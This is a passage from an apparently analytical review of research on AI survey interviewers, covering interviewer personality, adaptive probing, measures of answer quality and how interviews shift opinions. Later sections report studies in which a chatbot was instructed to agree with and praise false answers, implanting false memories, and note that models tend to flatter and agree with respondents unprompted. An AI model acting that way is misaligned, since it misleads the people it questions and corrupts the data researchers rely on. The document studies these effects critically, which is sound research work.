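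People in the three personality groups mostly talked for longer, not faster, possibly because their interviewers asked more follow-up questions. That would explain why an interviewer designed to be direct and avoid small talk took seven minutes longer than the neutral one, which is otherwise odd. Virtual Incentives doesn't report how many follow-up questions each interviewer asked, so the test can't show whether people talked longer because of the interviewer's better manner or because they were asked more questions.

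The paper also does not report the group sizes, the spread of the word counts, any significance tests or whether assignment was random. If the groups were equal, with about 62 people each, and the standard deviation was 800 words (a guess), differences of less than about 280 words could easily be due to chance. The humorous interviewer's lead of 541 words over the neutral one would exceed that threshold, but the empathetic interviewer's lead of 214 words would not, and neither would the humorous interviewer's lead over the authoritative one.

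Both companies would benefit if clients wanted interviewers with personalities. Outset already offers an "empathy" setting that controls how much the interviewer echoes people's answers and responds with warmth (Runkle, *Setting level of "empathy" for your AI moderator*). Virtual Incentives has toned down its conclusions. It equated higher engagement with better data quality in an earlier version of its page, but now mainly claims longer conversations.

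Virtual Incentives' second test, reported in *Why Adaptive Interviewing Will Be The Most Valuable Research Tool*, had a smaller effect. Men who received humorous wording wrote 14 percent more words than men who received standard wording. Participants were also more likely to feel positive about the survey with humour (40 percent against 29 percent). The company gives no sample size and no word counts for women, so it is hard to know whether humour helped overall. It calls the humour "adaptive", but the test compared two fixed styles.

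### What the extra words contain

The best recent experiment on tone measured both what people disclosed and how much. *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure* (Wang, 2026) randomly assigned 360 people to read one of three replies from an AI legal assistant to an invented refund dispute. The replies gave the same legal advice at about the same length, but in a rational, mildly empathetic or highly empathetic tone. Participants then wrote what they would add if they continued the conversation, and two coders sorted each piece of information by type.

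| | Rational | Mildly empathetic | Highly empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the case needs (average number) | 3.53 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Unneeded personal details (average number) | 0.52 | 1.35 | 2.82 |
| Expressions of distress (average number) | 0.22 | 0.65 | 1.18 |
| Mentions family relationships | 4.2% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Mentions personal finances | 5.0% | 18.3% | 28.3% |
| Mentions other people's information | 1.7% | 6.7% | 23.3% |

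Empathy led people to disclose more of every kind of information except the kind the assistant needed. The three groups averaged 0.99, 3.09 and 6.13 on a score for unneeded disclosure that gives more weight to more sensitive information. A researcher who measured engagement by word count would have counted all of this as greater engagement.

Part of the effect may come from the highly empathetic reply's invitation to "slowly tell me more background" rather than from its warmth, an overlap Wang acknowledges. The mildly empathetic reply is a cleaner comparison because it encouraged disclosure much less, and it still tripled the score. But participants read only one reply and imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, so they had no secrets of their own at risk.

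Whether such details are a drawback also depends on the study's purpose. In the bus survey, the most useful thing the commuter told the interviewer was a detail about his personal finances, that he had lost half an hour's pay. To judge an empathetic interviewer, a researcher would have to decide beforehand which details the study needs, then count those separately from the rest.

Wang's experiment and the one with Kaya and Albert measured different things, which may explain why warmth increased disclosure in one and seemed to reduce it in the other. Wang's participants were adding to a story for an assistant that was helping them, while the job applicants were deciding what a potential employer would see.

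People's opinions of an interviewer are a poor substitute for either measure. Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of competence and warmth on reactions to human and AI*, had 1,067 people judge written descriptions of job interviewers who were human or AI, competent or not, and warm or not. Warmth mattered more than competence. The study separated two qualities that Kaya and Albert mixed together, but its participants only read about the interviews they judged. AI interviewers may also have the most room to improve in warmth. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint for politeness, clarity, impartiality and compassion, with compassion the lowest of the four.

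### Choosing a style or inferring it

Virtual Incentives proposes two next steps. In one, respondents would design their interviewer before the interview, using scales such as formal to casual or reserved to enthusiastic, much like the chatbot sliders that Jayasiriwardene and colleagues tested. In the other, the system would infer a suitable style from earlier interviews and signals during the current one, such as the length of answers or the respondent's tone of voice. The two could also be combined, with the respondent choosing a starting style and the system adjusting it.

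The company points out that the style people prefer may not be the one that keeps them engaged. The results for Kaya and Albert offer some support for this. Applicants found Kaya at least as likable as Albert but were more willing to share things after talking to Albert.

Inference has a different weakness because the system needs a goal. In the earlier version of the proposal, the AI tracks what "drives engagement" and refines the style accordingly. If engagement means word count, the system will learn whichever style makes people write most, and the unneeded details in Wang's experiment would count as a success. A better goal would be the number of relevant facts or reasons per interview, though someone would have to define those for every study.

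### Changing an interviewer's traits partway through

No published study appears to have changed an AI interviewer's traits during interviews with real respondents. Recent systems usually adapt something else. For example, *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes an interviewer that adapts its questions to how much the respondent knows. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) fits an agent's persona to each participant and measures rapport, but the agent is not an interviewer.

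*A Robot That Listens* (2025) may have the closest design. A robot asked people nine increasingly personal questions, from ice-breakers to questions about their closest relationships, and in some conditions it reacted to the sentiment of their answers. Its personality stayed the same throughout each conversation, though its reactions varied. The table shows what each line of work lacks.

| System | Talks to real people | Interviews them | Traits change during the conversation |
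|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya and Albert | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neutral, empathetic, authoritative and humorous interviewers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot that reacts to sentiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Herr Schneider | Yes | No, he mostly answers | Yes |
| Chatbot with eight sliders | Yes | No, it gives advice | Yes |
| PERSONA | No | No | Yes |

*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, concludes that researchers still need to find out whether these interviewers can build rapport.

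Results from interviewers with fixed personalities can't simply be combined to predict the effect of changing personality during an interview. Albert was reserved throughout his interviews, but a respondent who has had ten friendly replies might take the same short "Understood" as a sign that she has said something wrong.

A researcher could test this with four groups. The first would have a warm interviewer throughout, and the second an assertive one. The third group's interviewer would switch from warm to assertive halfway through, and the fourth's from assertive to warm. Everyone would get the same questions, and the switch would come at a fixed point so that it couldn't depend on the respondent's answers.

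Suppose that in the second half of the interview, respondents share an average of 5 relevant facts with the always-warm interviewer and 6 with the always-assertive one. If only the current manner matters, the interviewer that switches from warm to assertive should also average 6. If it averages 4.5, the switch has reduced the average by 1.5 facts, and staying warm would have been better.

The researcher would need about 250 people per group, or roughly 1,000 completed interviews in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as Albert's. That is four times as many participants as in the test by Virtual Incentives and Outset.

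## Interviewers that adapt their questions

Researchers know much more about AI interviewers that adapt their questions but keep the same manner. These interviewers have questioned thousands of people, and the results show how a program can choose its next question and which measures of an answer's quality are worth using.

### An interviewer that adjusts to expertise

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Turku described an interviewer that estimates how much each respondent knows and sets the depth of its questions to match. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* reports a test in which it asked people about using language models at work. It runs on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model, on the researchers' own computers, so the answers never go to an outside company. The same model carries out five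 steps, with a separate prompt for each:

1. Before the interview, it turns the researchers' plan (topics, priorities, tone and ethical rules) into a system prompt that governs all the later steps.
2. It opens with an easy question on a high-priority topic.
3. After every answer, it rates the respondent as novice, basic, advanced or expert. The rating depends on how well the person uses technical terms, gets checkable facts right, explains causes and trade-offs, and applies knowledge to a problem.
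4. It writes a short acknowledgement, a transition and a new question. Novices get questions about their own experience, while experts have to compare or evaluate solutions.
5. It compares the new question with all the earlier ones. If the question asks for the same information in different words, the program returns to step 4 and writes another.

Suppose this program ran the bus survey. If a woman wrote "It's late a lot", the program might rate her as a novice and ask what happens on a day when the bus is late. If she instead wrote that any queue at the bridge delays the 5:40 because it has the same running time as the midday service, the program might rate her as advanced and ask whether a longer running time or an extra bus would help more. If the program had already asked why the bus runs late, step 5 should block "What causes the delays?"

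The program logs each answer, the rating and the evidence for it, the proposed question and the decision to accept or rewrite it, so a researcher can see that a respondent got a hard question because the program had rated her as an expert. But the model generated the text given as evidence, and that evidence may not be what produced the rating. A researcher could test this by removing the cited evidence from an answer, running step 3 again and checking whether the rating changes.

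### Checking the parts and checking the data

The researchers tested the interviewer on 246 people, who answered 16 questions each. Its final rating of a person's expertise matched the person's own rating in 194 cases (78.9 percent) and was more than one level away in only four. Its follow-up questions were deeper for people with higher ratings, averaging 1.42 for novices and 3.56 for experts on a scale from 1 (describe something) to 4 (evaluate or solve something). The correlation between rating and depth was 0.79.

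These results show that two parts of the program worked as designed, but they don't show that the interviews produced better data, because the study had no comparison group and nobody scored the quality of the answers. Respondents rated the questions' relevance 4.41 out of 5 and their overall satisfaction 4.38, but they might have liked a fixed list of questions just as much.

The evidence for the repeat check is even weaker. Step 5 accepted 94 percent of the 3,690 proposed follow-ups and sent 221 back. This acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a check that accepted every question would score 100 percent. No person checked the accepted questions for repeats, so it's unclear how many repeats reached respondents.

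The ratings and the questions may also reinforce each other. The program rates people partly on how well they compare and evaluate, but it asks novices only for descriptions and experiences. A transport planner whose first answer was "It's a bus" could get a run of easy questions and have little chance to correct the impression. The researchers don't report whether people rated their own expertise before or after the interview. If they did it afterwards, the level of the questions could have influenced their self-ratings too, which would make the agreement less impressive.

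A fairer test would randomly assign half of the respondents to questions of medium depth, whatever they said, and compare the answers.

Giving each task its own step at least makes sense, because a single prompt doesn't control an interviewer very well. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a voice version of GPT-4o an outline and a short prompt, then classified all 428 of its turns in interviews with 15 students. The model was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7 percent of the turns that contained a question contained at least two, and students often answered only the first. Just 4.9 percent of all turns were probes that asked for an example or more detail. The true share may be higher, because turns with several questions went into a separate category, but the model mostly acknowledged answers and moved on.

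### What a probe adds

The largest experiment on AI probing comes from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,800 people to one of three online surveys. One had no probes. In another, a chatbot suggested a category for each answer and asked the respondent to confirm it. In the third, the chatbot asked for more detail, or for a clearer answer if the first made no sense. It could ask one probe per question. The questions covered the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and the respondent's job.

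Three coders, who didn't know which group a respondent was in, judged the answers to the two opinion questions. Requests for detail (probes) raised the share of specific answers by about 51 percentage points and the share that gave a reason by about 38 points. The gains were much larger for the question about the most important problem (72 and 62 points) than for the one about the economy (30 and 12 points). That makes sense, because the group without probes had already answered a separate question about why they held their view of the economy. Probes had no clear effect on whether answers were relevant, complete or easy to understand, but nearly all answers were relevant even without them.

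These large effects come from asking a follow-up question, not from adapting it. The chatbot probed at least 96 percent of the answers, and most of its probes asked for elaboration. A fixed "Can you tell me more about that?" after every answer might have achieved much of the same gain, but no group received one. Because the chatbot probed nearly every answer, the results provide little evidence for Barari and colleagues' conclusion that it could generally identify when an answer needed elaboration.

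The burden on respondents was small. The average survey took six minutes with requests for detail and three without them. The first request raised dropout by 2 or 3 percentage points, and later ones didn't raise it further. Respondents who finished rated the survey slightly worse for ease, frustration and satisfaction, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the people who disliked it most had probably already dropped out.

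### When respondents agree with the wrong code

Survey researchers usually sort open answers into categories, or codes, after the interview. In the confirmation group, the chatbot did this during the interview and asked respondents whether it had understood them. Human coders later sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question. The table shows how often the respondents and the human coders accepted the chatbot's code.

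| Question | Respondents confirmed the code | Human coders agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| News source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to whatever an interviewer suggests. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5 percent of the time, while the coders decided that no category fitted 10 to 40 percent of the answers. Some of the gap could also be the coders' mistakes, since respondents know what they meant.

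The chatbot used a model from the GPT-3 family, and the survey ran in July 2024. A current model would probably suggest fewer wrong codes, but respondents might still agree with the wrong ones. Job applicants went along slightly more often with the assertive Albert than with the friendly Kaya, so a chatbot that became more assertive might get more confirmations without coding answers more accurately. Letting respondents choose from a list of categories should help, because they would have no single suggestion to agree with.

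### AI and human interviewers in the same chat window

Unlike these experiments, *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI interviewer with human ones. In the study, 41 university students typed their answers to questions about getting academic help. An AI interviewed 20 of them, and one of two trained but non-expert humans interviewed each of the other 21. Both kinds of interviewer used the same guide and chat window, and students knew which kind they had.

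| Average per interview | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance to the question (1–5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The AI interviewer collected 65 percent more text than the human interviewers because it asked more than twice as many questions. It needed about 3 seconds to produce a question, while the humans needed 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question. The number of questions also depended on a limit the researchers had set, which seven of the 20 AI interviews reached. Individual answers were shorter with the AI, though that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

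The researchers found no significant difference in specificity, but their result doesn't rule out a half-point advantage for human interviewers, which would be important on a five-point scale. The interval for the difference runs from 0.71 points in favour of the humans to 0.36 in favour of the AI. It is wider than an ordinary 95 percent interval because it allows for nine comparisons.

Excluding the first day of interviews makes the result less favourable to the AI. The AI interviewer malfunctioned that day, and the researchers discarded its four interviews but kept the four by human interviewers, in which answers were unusually vague. Without that day, the interval runs from 0.94 points in favour of the humans to 0.21 in favour of the AI. If scores vary as much as they did here, a study would need about 75 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter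 of a point.

Students could skip any question. Five of the 20 interviewed by the AI did so, 22 times in all, and none of those interviewed by a human did. The five may have felt less obliged to answer a machine, or they may have tired of its many probes.

*AI Conversational Interviewing*, a larger study, also found signs of fatigue. It analysed 571 people in Germany who discussed migration policy with an AI interviewer by text or voice. In text interviews, answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange, and many people said they would prefer a standard survey next time. If an interviewer changed personality at the tenth exchange, shorter answers could be mistaken for a reaction to the change. A study would need a comparison group whose interviewer stayed the same to show how much of the decline was fatigue.

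Respondents rated this interviewer well, including for impartiality, which is encouraging on such a divisive topic. But the ratings measure impressions, and people may find an interviewer impartial because it seems to share their view. The ratings also come from a selected group. The researchers assigned 1,039 people to interviews but lost about a quarter because they couldn't match interviews to survey answers. Others dropped out, especially those who had to use voice.

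### Testing on simulated respondents

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so a developer may want to test an interviewer on simulated respondents first. Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) built *InterviewPlayground* for this purpose. Each simulated respondent has a short persona and a low, medium or high level of each of six characteristics: knowledge of the topic, understanding of questions, self-reflection, memory, wordiness and willingness to disclose. It also has 200 written memories, only six of which concern the interview topic.

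When the interviewer asks a question, the program retrieves the five memories closest to it in meaning. For respondents with poor recall, it adds random noise to this search, so they sometimes miss the relevant memory. A language model then writes an answer from the persona, the characteristics, the retrieved memories and the conversation so far. After 30 interviews, the program scores the interviewer on ten measures, including how much of the planned guide the answers covered, how many leading questions it asked and how comfortable respondents seemed.

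To check these scores, the researchers ran five AI interviewers on three topics, with both simulated respondents and 450 real people. This gave 15 pairs of simulated and real average scores for each measure. The correlation between the two averaged 0.86 across the ten measures plus the number of turns and the length of answers.

| Measure | Correlation between simulated and human studies |
|---|---|
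| Supportive or rapport-building statements | 1.00 |
| Leading questions | 0.98 |
| Coverage of the interview guide | 0.95 |
| Amount of relevant material | 0.74 |
| Overall experience | 0.67 |
| Comfort | 0.60 |

The simulation did best on the interviewer's behaviour, which is not surprising because an interviewer prompted to be encouraging will encourage both real and simulated people. The simulation did worst on how people felt. With only 15 pairs, the correlation for comfort could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.85.

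The researchers also compared transcripts and found that repeated questions were the most common cause of a bad experience in both settings. One person told the interviewer that it had asked the same thing six times. A working repeat check would therefore be valuable, though the Turku study didn't establish that it had one.

Simulated respondents tended to say when they were uncomfortable, with remarks such as "I don't really want to get into it", and the interviewer then moved on. Real people more often kept quiet about it and complained afterwards. An interviewer that became gentler whenever someone sounded uncomfortable could therefore do well in simulation but miss most of the discomfort in real interviews.

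The validation doesn't cover changes of personality, since none of the five interviewers was designed to change its traits during an interview. It also doesn't cover respondents' honesty. The researchers left hostile and uncooperative respondents out of the simulation, and none of the six characteristics makes a respondent exaggerate to impress an interviewer. Hostility, uncooperativeness and exaggeration are the reactions that a change in the interviewer's manner is most likely to affect.

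### Choosing measures for a changing interviewer

A researcher who wants to test such an interviewer needs a measure of answer quality that doesn't simply reward one personality. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) tested ten candidate measures on 343 archived interviews from 14 research projects. GPT-5.4 rated 16,940 answers on most of the measures, then rated how closely each answer matched its project's published findings. The table shows how well some of the measures predicted that match when the researchers considered all ten together. The coefficients are standardised, so they can be compared.

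| Measure | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the study's research questions | 0.536 |
| Shows why something matters to the person | 0.137 |
| Specificity | 0.056 |
| Length | 0.048 |
| Relevance to the question just asked | 0.039 |
| Clarity | 0.001 |

Relevance to the research questions was by far the best predictor. This is partly because of the method, since published findings are about the research questions and relevant answers will tend to resemble them. The same model also made both ratings, although the result held when the researchers used Gemini instead. The more useful finding may be that length and specificity added little once relevance was known.

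**Length** transfers poorly as a measure because it depends on how many questions the interviewer asks, and because warmth can increase it without adding anything useful, as happened with the legal assistant's empathetic replies. It is still worth recording, along with the number of probes, to measure the burden on respondents.

Researchers can reuse the specificity measure if coders see only the answers, because the tone of a question could influence their scores. Researchers should also leave out details the study doesn't need.

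**Relevance** is the best of the three, provided that researchers write down their questions before the interviews. Relevance to the question just asked is less useful, since answers in the comparison of AI and human interviewers averaged 4.9 out of 5, which left almost no room for improvement. InterviewPlayground measures relevant material by multiplying each answer's relevance (0, 1 or 2) by its length, which can favour long answers over relevant ones. "Late twice a week. I miss my connection and lose half an hour's pay" has 14 words and would score 2 × 14 = 28. A 40-word ramble about buses in general, with a relevance of 1, would score 40, so an interviewer that made people ramble could score higher than one that got short, relevant answers.

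**Accuracy** carries over best in principle, because the truth about a respondent's week doesn't depend on the interviewer's manner. None of these studies measured it, as none checked respondents' answers against independent records. Such a check is often possible for facts, but not for opinions, which have no independent record and which the interview itself can change. In the bus survey, researchers could compare answers about how often the 5:40 ran late with the operator's location data. This would reveal whether people began to overstate the delays after the interviewer became sympathetic, even if their answers also became longer, more specific and more relevant.

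## Two experiments in which an AI interviewer changed answers or memories

Explaining an opinion to an interviewer may strengthen or weaken it. The best evidence on whether AI interviewers have this effect comes from an American survey experiment on political opinions, in which the interviewer had instructions not to lead people. In an older experiment on eyewitnesses, the researchers misled people on purpose.

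### Five versions of one survey

In a draft paper, *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to five versions of a survey. The survey had two closed questions, each with seven possible answers. One was whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and the other was whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the country.

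| Version | What people did for each issue |
|---|---|
| Closed only | Answered the closed question |
| Closed, then "why" | Answered the closed question, then explained why they held their position |
| Closed, then AI | Answered the closed question, then had an AI interview about it |
| AI, then closed | Had an AI interview, then answered the closed question |
| AI only | Had an AI interview |

Everyone then answered questions about their personality and politics, followed by the two closed questions. Most people had already answered the closed questions once, so the researchers could see who had changed their answer.

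The AI interviewer was supposed to ask no more than three follow-up questions per issue. It got people to write more than twice as much as the single "why" question did, and to give more reasons (0.75 more on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs).

### When the interview came first

People who had the AI interview before the closed question scored 0.35 points higher than the other groups on the seven-point scale of support for letting immigrants stay (95 percent interval 0.13 to 0.57). The interview made no detectable difference to answers about tariffs.

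The immigration shift is about 0.18 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much people differ, but it could still mislead a researcher. If last year's survey had only closed questions and this year's started with an AI interview, public opinion would seem to have moved even if it had not.

The interview may not have caused the whole shift. Just before the closed question, this group also read a request for a summary that began "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through". That wording alone could have encouraged people to reconsider. About 60 people who should have answered the immigration question at this stage also did not, because of what Austin and colleagues believe was a fault with the "next" button. These missing answers are unlikely to explain the result. Even if all 60 people belonged to the group that had the interview first, they would need to have been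 about two points less supportive than average to produce the whole shift.

Other studies also ask closed questions after the interview, as the German study in *AI Conversational Interviewing* did with its questions about migration. Its interviewer had instructions to stay neutral, but no group answered the closed questions first, so the study can't show whether the conversation changed participants' answers.

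### How much of the change comes from giving reasons

When the AI interview came after the closed question, more people gave a different answer at the end of the survey. Their answers also became slightly more extreme on average. The table compares both follow-ups with the group that had only closed questions, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Measure and follow-up | Immigration | Tariffs |
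|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, after "why" | +6 points (2 to 11) | +3 points (−1 to 7) |
| Changed their answer, after AI | +13 points (9 to 18) | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Extremity, after "why" | +0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | +0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) |
| Extremity, after AI | +0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) | +0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

The first two rows are in percentage points. Extremity is the distance between an answer and the middle of the scale. A woman who moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" goes from two steps away to three, so her extremity rises by 1. A man who moves from "somewhat agree" to "somewhat disagree" has changed sides, but his extremity stays the same. An average rise of 0.064 is what would happen if one person in 16 moved a step further from the middle and nobody else moved. (The lower limit of 0.02 for tariffs is probably a misprint for 0.002, since the other intervals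 are nearly symmetrical.)

The AI interview seems to have unsettled answers more than the "why" question did. On immigration, the rise was 13 points after the AI interview and 6 after the "why" question. On tariffs, it was 8 points and 3. But the AI interview also took longer and included several questions instead of one. Three fixed follow-up questions might have had the same effect, but no group received them.

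For extremity, the evidence that AI adds anything to the effect of the fixed "why" question is very weak. The AI's effect is larger by 0.007 on immigration and 0.021 on tariffs, and both differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Giving reasons may account for nearly all of the AI's effect. Austin and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed question had a similar effect. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a news summary from their own institute, IDEA at The Ohio State University, leaves this out, so a reader would conclude that talking to an AI had polarised people.

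The researchers also tested whether the interview had more effect on the answers of some kinds of people, such as extraverts or those who follow politics closely. Of the 588 comparisons they made across all their outcomes, 22 were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly 29 expected by chance. A designer therefore can't use this experiment to decide which respondents need a more cautious interviewer.

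A changed answer may be no less accurate than the original. It is hard to know whether a person's quick answer or their considered one is their real view, and Austin and colleagues don't claim to know. Ordinary surveys have a similar problem, since *AI Conversational Interviewing* points out that a list of answers can suggest ideas to respondents. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI can make it hard to distinguish measuring opinion from manufacturing it. Which answer is more useful probably depends on the purpose. A pollster predicting tomorrow's vote may want the quick answer, while a council planning a bus lane may prefer to know what residents think after reflection.

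### How an interviewer can influence people without leading them

The interviewer's prompt in this experiment prohibited leading questions, but it also instructed the model to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments that might change their minds. That is difficult to do without mentioning a counter-argument. For example, "Would you still want the bus lane if it made car journeys longer?" doesn't push for either answer, but it gives a respondent who had never thought about car journeys a reason to hesitate.

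The researchers used a model to check the transcripts. The interviewer broke a rule in its prompt in about half of the interviews, and in more than 95 percent of those it asked two questions at once. The interviewer corrected respondents in about 6 percent of interviews and pushed back against their views in about 5 percent. These last two figures are probably too high, because many of the flagged remarks only asked for an example or more detail. Open pressure is therefore unlikely to explain much of the change in people's answers.

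The interviewer broadened the discussion in about 70 percent of interviews, which may matter more. The order of the questions also affected which reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if the AI interview came after the closed question, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if it came before. Of the 41 reasons the researchers tracked, about nine differed significantly between the two orders, compared with about two expected by chance. People seem to have drawn on different considerations depending on how the conversation began, which could change their answers even if the interviewer asked no leading questions.

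### Misleading questions and a chatbot that agrees

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, studied a much more deliberate form of influence. They showed 200 people a silent security film of an armed robbery and later tested their memory of it. Before the test, three of the four groups answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the film, five of which contained false information. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the shop where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

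One group answered these questions in an online form and another in a chat with a scripted chatbot. The third group talked to a generative chatbot, which asked the same questions but also commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. For example, when someone said there was a camera, it replied that this was correct and that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and it praised the person's attention to detail.

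The table shows how many of the five false details people reported as memories, as a percentage.

| Group | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of details, not of people. The 36.4 percent means that people in that group averaged 1.82 false memories out of a possible five. Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users who were misled, but that share could be much higher.

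The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the 9.6-point difference between them is the best estimate of what the feedback added. The difference between the scripted chatbot and the online form could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the chat format itself did harm. The feedback combined agreement, praise and new false details, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. A scripted chatbot that replied "Correct" to every answer might have had nearly as large an effect as the language model.

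The false memories from the generative chatbot lasted at least a week. Its group still had about the same number, and people remained more confident in them than the comparison group was in its own errors. But the comparison group, which had seen no misleading questions, now had almost twice as many false memories as before, so the ratio between the two groups fell from 3.4 to 1.8.

No survey organisation would give its interviewer these instructions, but a model could do a milder version of the same thing by accident. Suppose the commuter says he missed his connection, and the model asks, "When the driver left without you, how long did you wait?" He never said he saw a driver leave. If he answers "twenty minutes" and the model replies, "That must have been infuriating, watching it go", the model has presented the invented scene twice, the second time with sympathy.

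Models also tend to agree with people without being told to. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that asks people about their inner experience at the moment a beeper sounded. Much of the design work went into making the model question people instead of agreeing with them. Respondents may be just as agreeable, since the people Barari and colleagues surveyed often accepted categories that human coders rejected.

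### Later experiments on memory

Nobody appears to have repeated the robbery experiment with a newer model. The nearest follow-up, by some of the same researchers, is *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), in which 180 people read an article. Four groups then read an honest summary of it, read a misleading summary, discussed it with an honest chatbot, or discussed it with a misleading one. A fifth group did neither. Adding an honest chatbot is useful because it separates the effect of having a conversation from the effect of hearing something false.

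According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misleading chatbot had the largest effect on false memories. Its users were also less confident in their accurate memories than people in the honest groups. In the robbery experiment, confidence in accurate memories hardly differed between groups. The follow-up tested only immediate recall, and its chatbot also misled people on purpose.

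The experiment in *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) was closer to normal use. Its 28 participants watched a 36-second film of an apparent robbery, then used GPT-4 to help them write a witness statement. Thirteen used the ordinary chatbot, and the other 15 used a version that followed a protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. That version asked questions like "What color was the vehicle?" and never ones like "Was the vehicle red?"

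An hour later, both groups got about 24 out of 50 factual questions right. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two versions were equally effective, but with so few people, either version could have been better by about three questions. They also had no group that wrote a statement without GPT-4, so the chatbot could have helped or harmed both groups equally.

The groups did differ in how they judged the intruder. On a scale from 3 to 21, where higher scores are more favourable, people with the ordinary chatbot gave him an average of 8.2 and people with the protocol gave him 10.0. The researchers tested four kinds of judgement, though, and this difference (p = 0.043) would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, a chatbot can change how witnesses interpret an event without changing how many facts they remember.

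A chatbot can also help people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had a chatbot take a brief first account from mock witnesses. This improved their memory in a later interview with a person, possibly because recalling an event soon after it happens makes it easier to recall later. The content of a chatbot's questions and replies therefore seems to matter more than whether people talk to one.

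### When the chatbot changes its position

Influence can also go from the respondent to the model. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 people and gave each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated the topic for at least ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that started on the opposite side. One group used a standard version, which had no personal information about them. The other used a personalised version, which had their age, job, a one-sentence self-description, some of their general opinions, and their written view on the topic. A third group read a statement of the opposing view instead.

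The table shows how far people and chatbots moved on average, on a five-point scale. The researchers measured the chatbot's final position by prompting it after the debate to rate its agreement with the topic.

| Group | People | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 0.75 | Not applicable |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The chatbots usually moved towards the person's view and ended up nearer the middle. With the standard version, the average gap between the two sides shrank from 3.5 points to 1.7. Kelley and Riedl had found models giving way in simulated debates, and these chatbots did the same with real people.

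Debating a chatbot did not move people's opinions detectably more than reading a statement did. Jiang and colleagues report that opinions "barely shifted", but the people who only read a statement moved by 0.75 points. The study measured only the size of each shift, so a move of one point towards the chatbot's position counted the same as a move of one point away. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The immigration shift of 0.35 on a seven-point scale would be about 0.23 on this one, which is within the margin of error of about 0.34 either way for the standard chatbot.

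The evidence for personalisation is weaker than the researchers suggest. They write that it amplified the shifts on both sides, but people with the personalised chatbot moved only 0.06 points more than people with the standard one. The difference between the chatbots themselves was larger, at 0.29 points, but calculations from the published averages and standard deviations suggest that it could also be due to chance. Six people swapped sides with the personalised chatbot and one with the standard chatbot, which is too few to support a conclusion.

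An interviewer has no position to give up, but its questions may still drift towards the respondent's view. After a passenger complains several times about the bus company, a model might start to ask "What else do they get wrong?", while it asks a satisfied passenger "What else do you like?" Each passenger would then hear questions that assume their view is right, and the survey would exaggerate the difference between their opinions.

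One debate, about whether websites should check users' ages with identity documents, shows how a question can contain an assumption. The chatbot mentioned that an independent organisation could monitor the checks, then asked the participant what criteria it should meet. The participant listed several and moved towards supporting the checks. Questions like this, which direct people to outside organisations or sources, came before a change of stance 83 percent of the time. That figure overstates their effect, because the researchers calculated it only for the 73 people whose opinions had changed by the end.

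### Which personalities people believe

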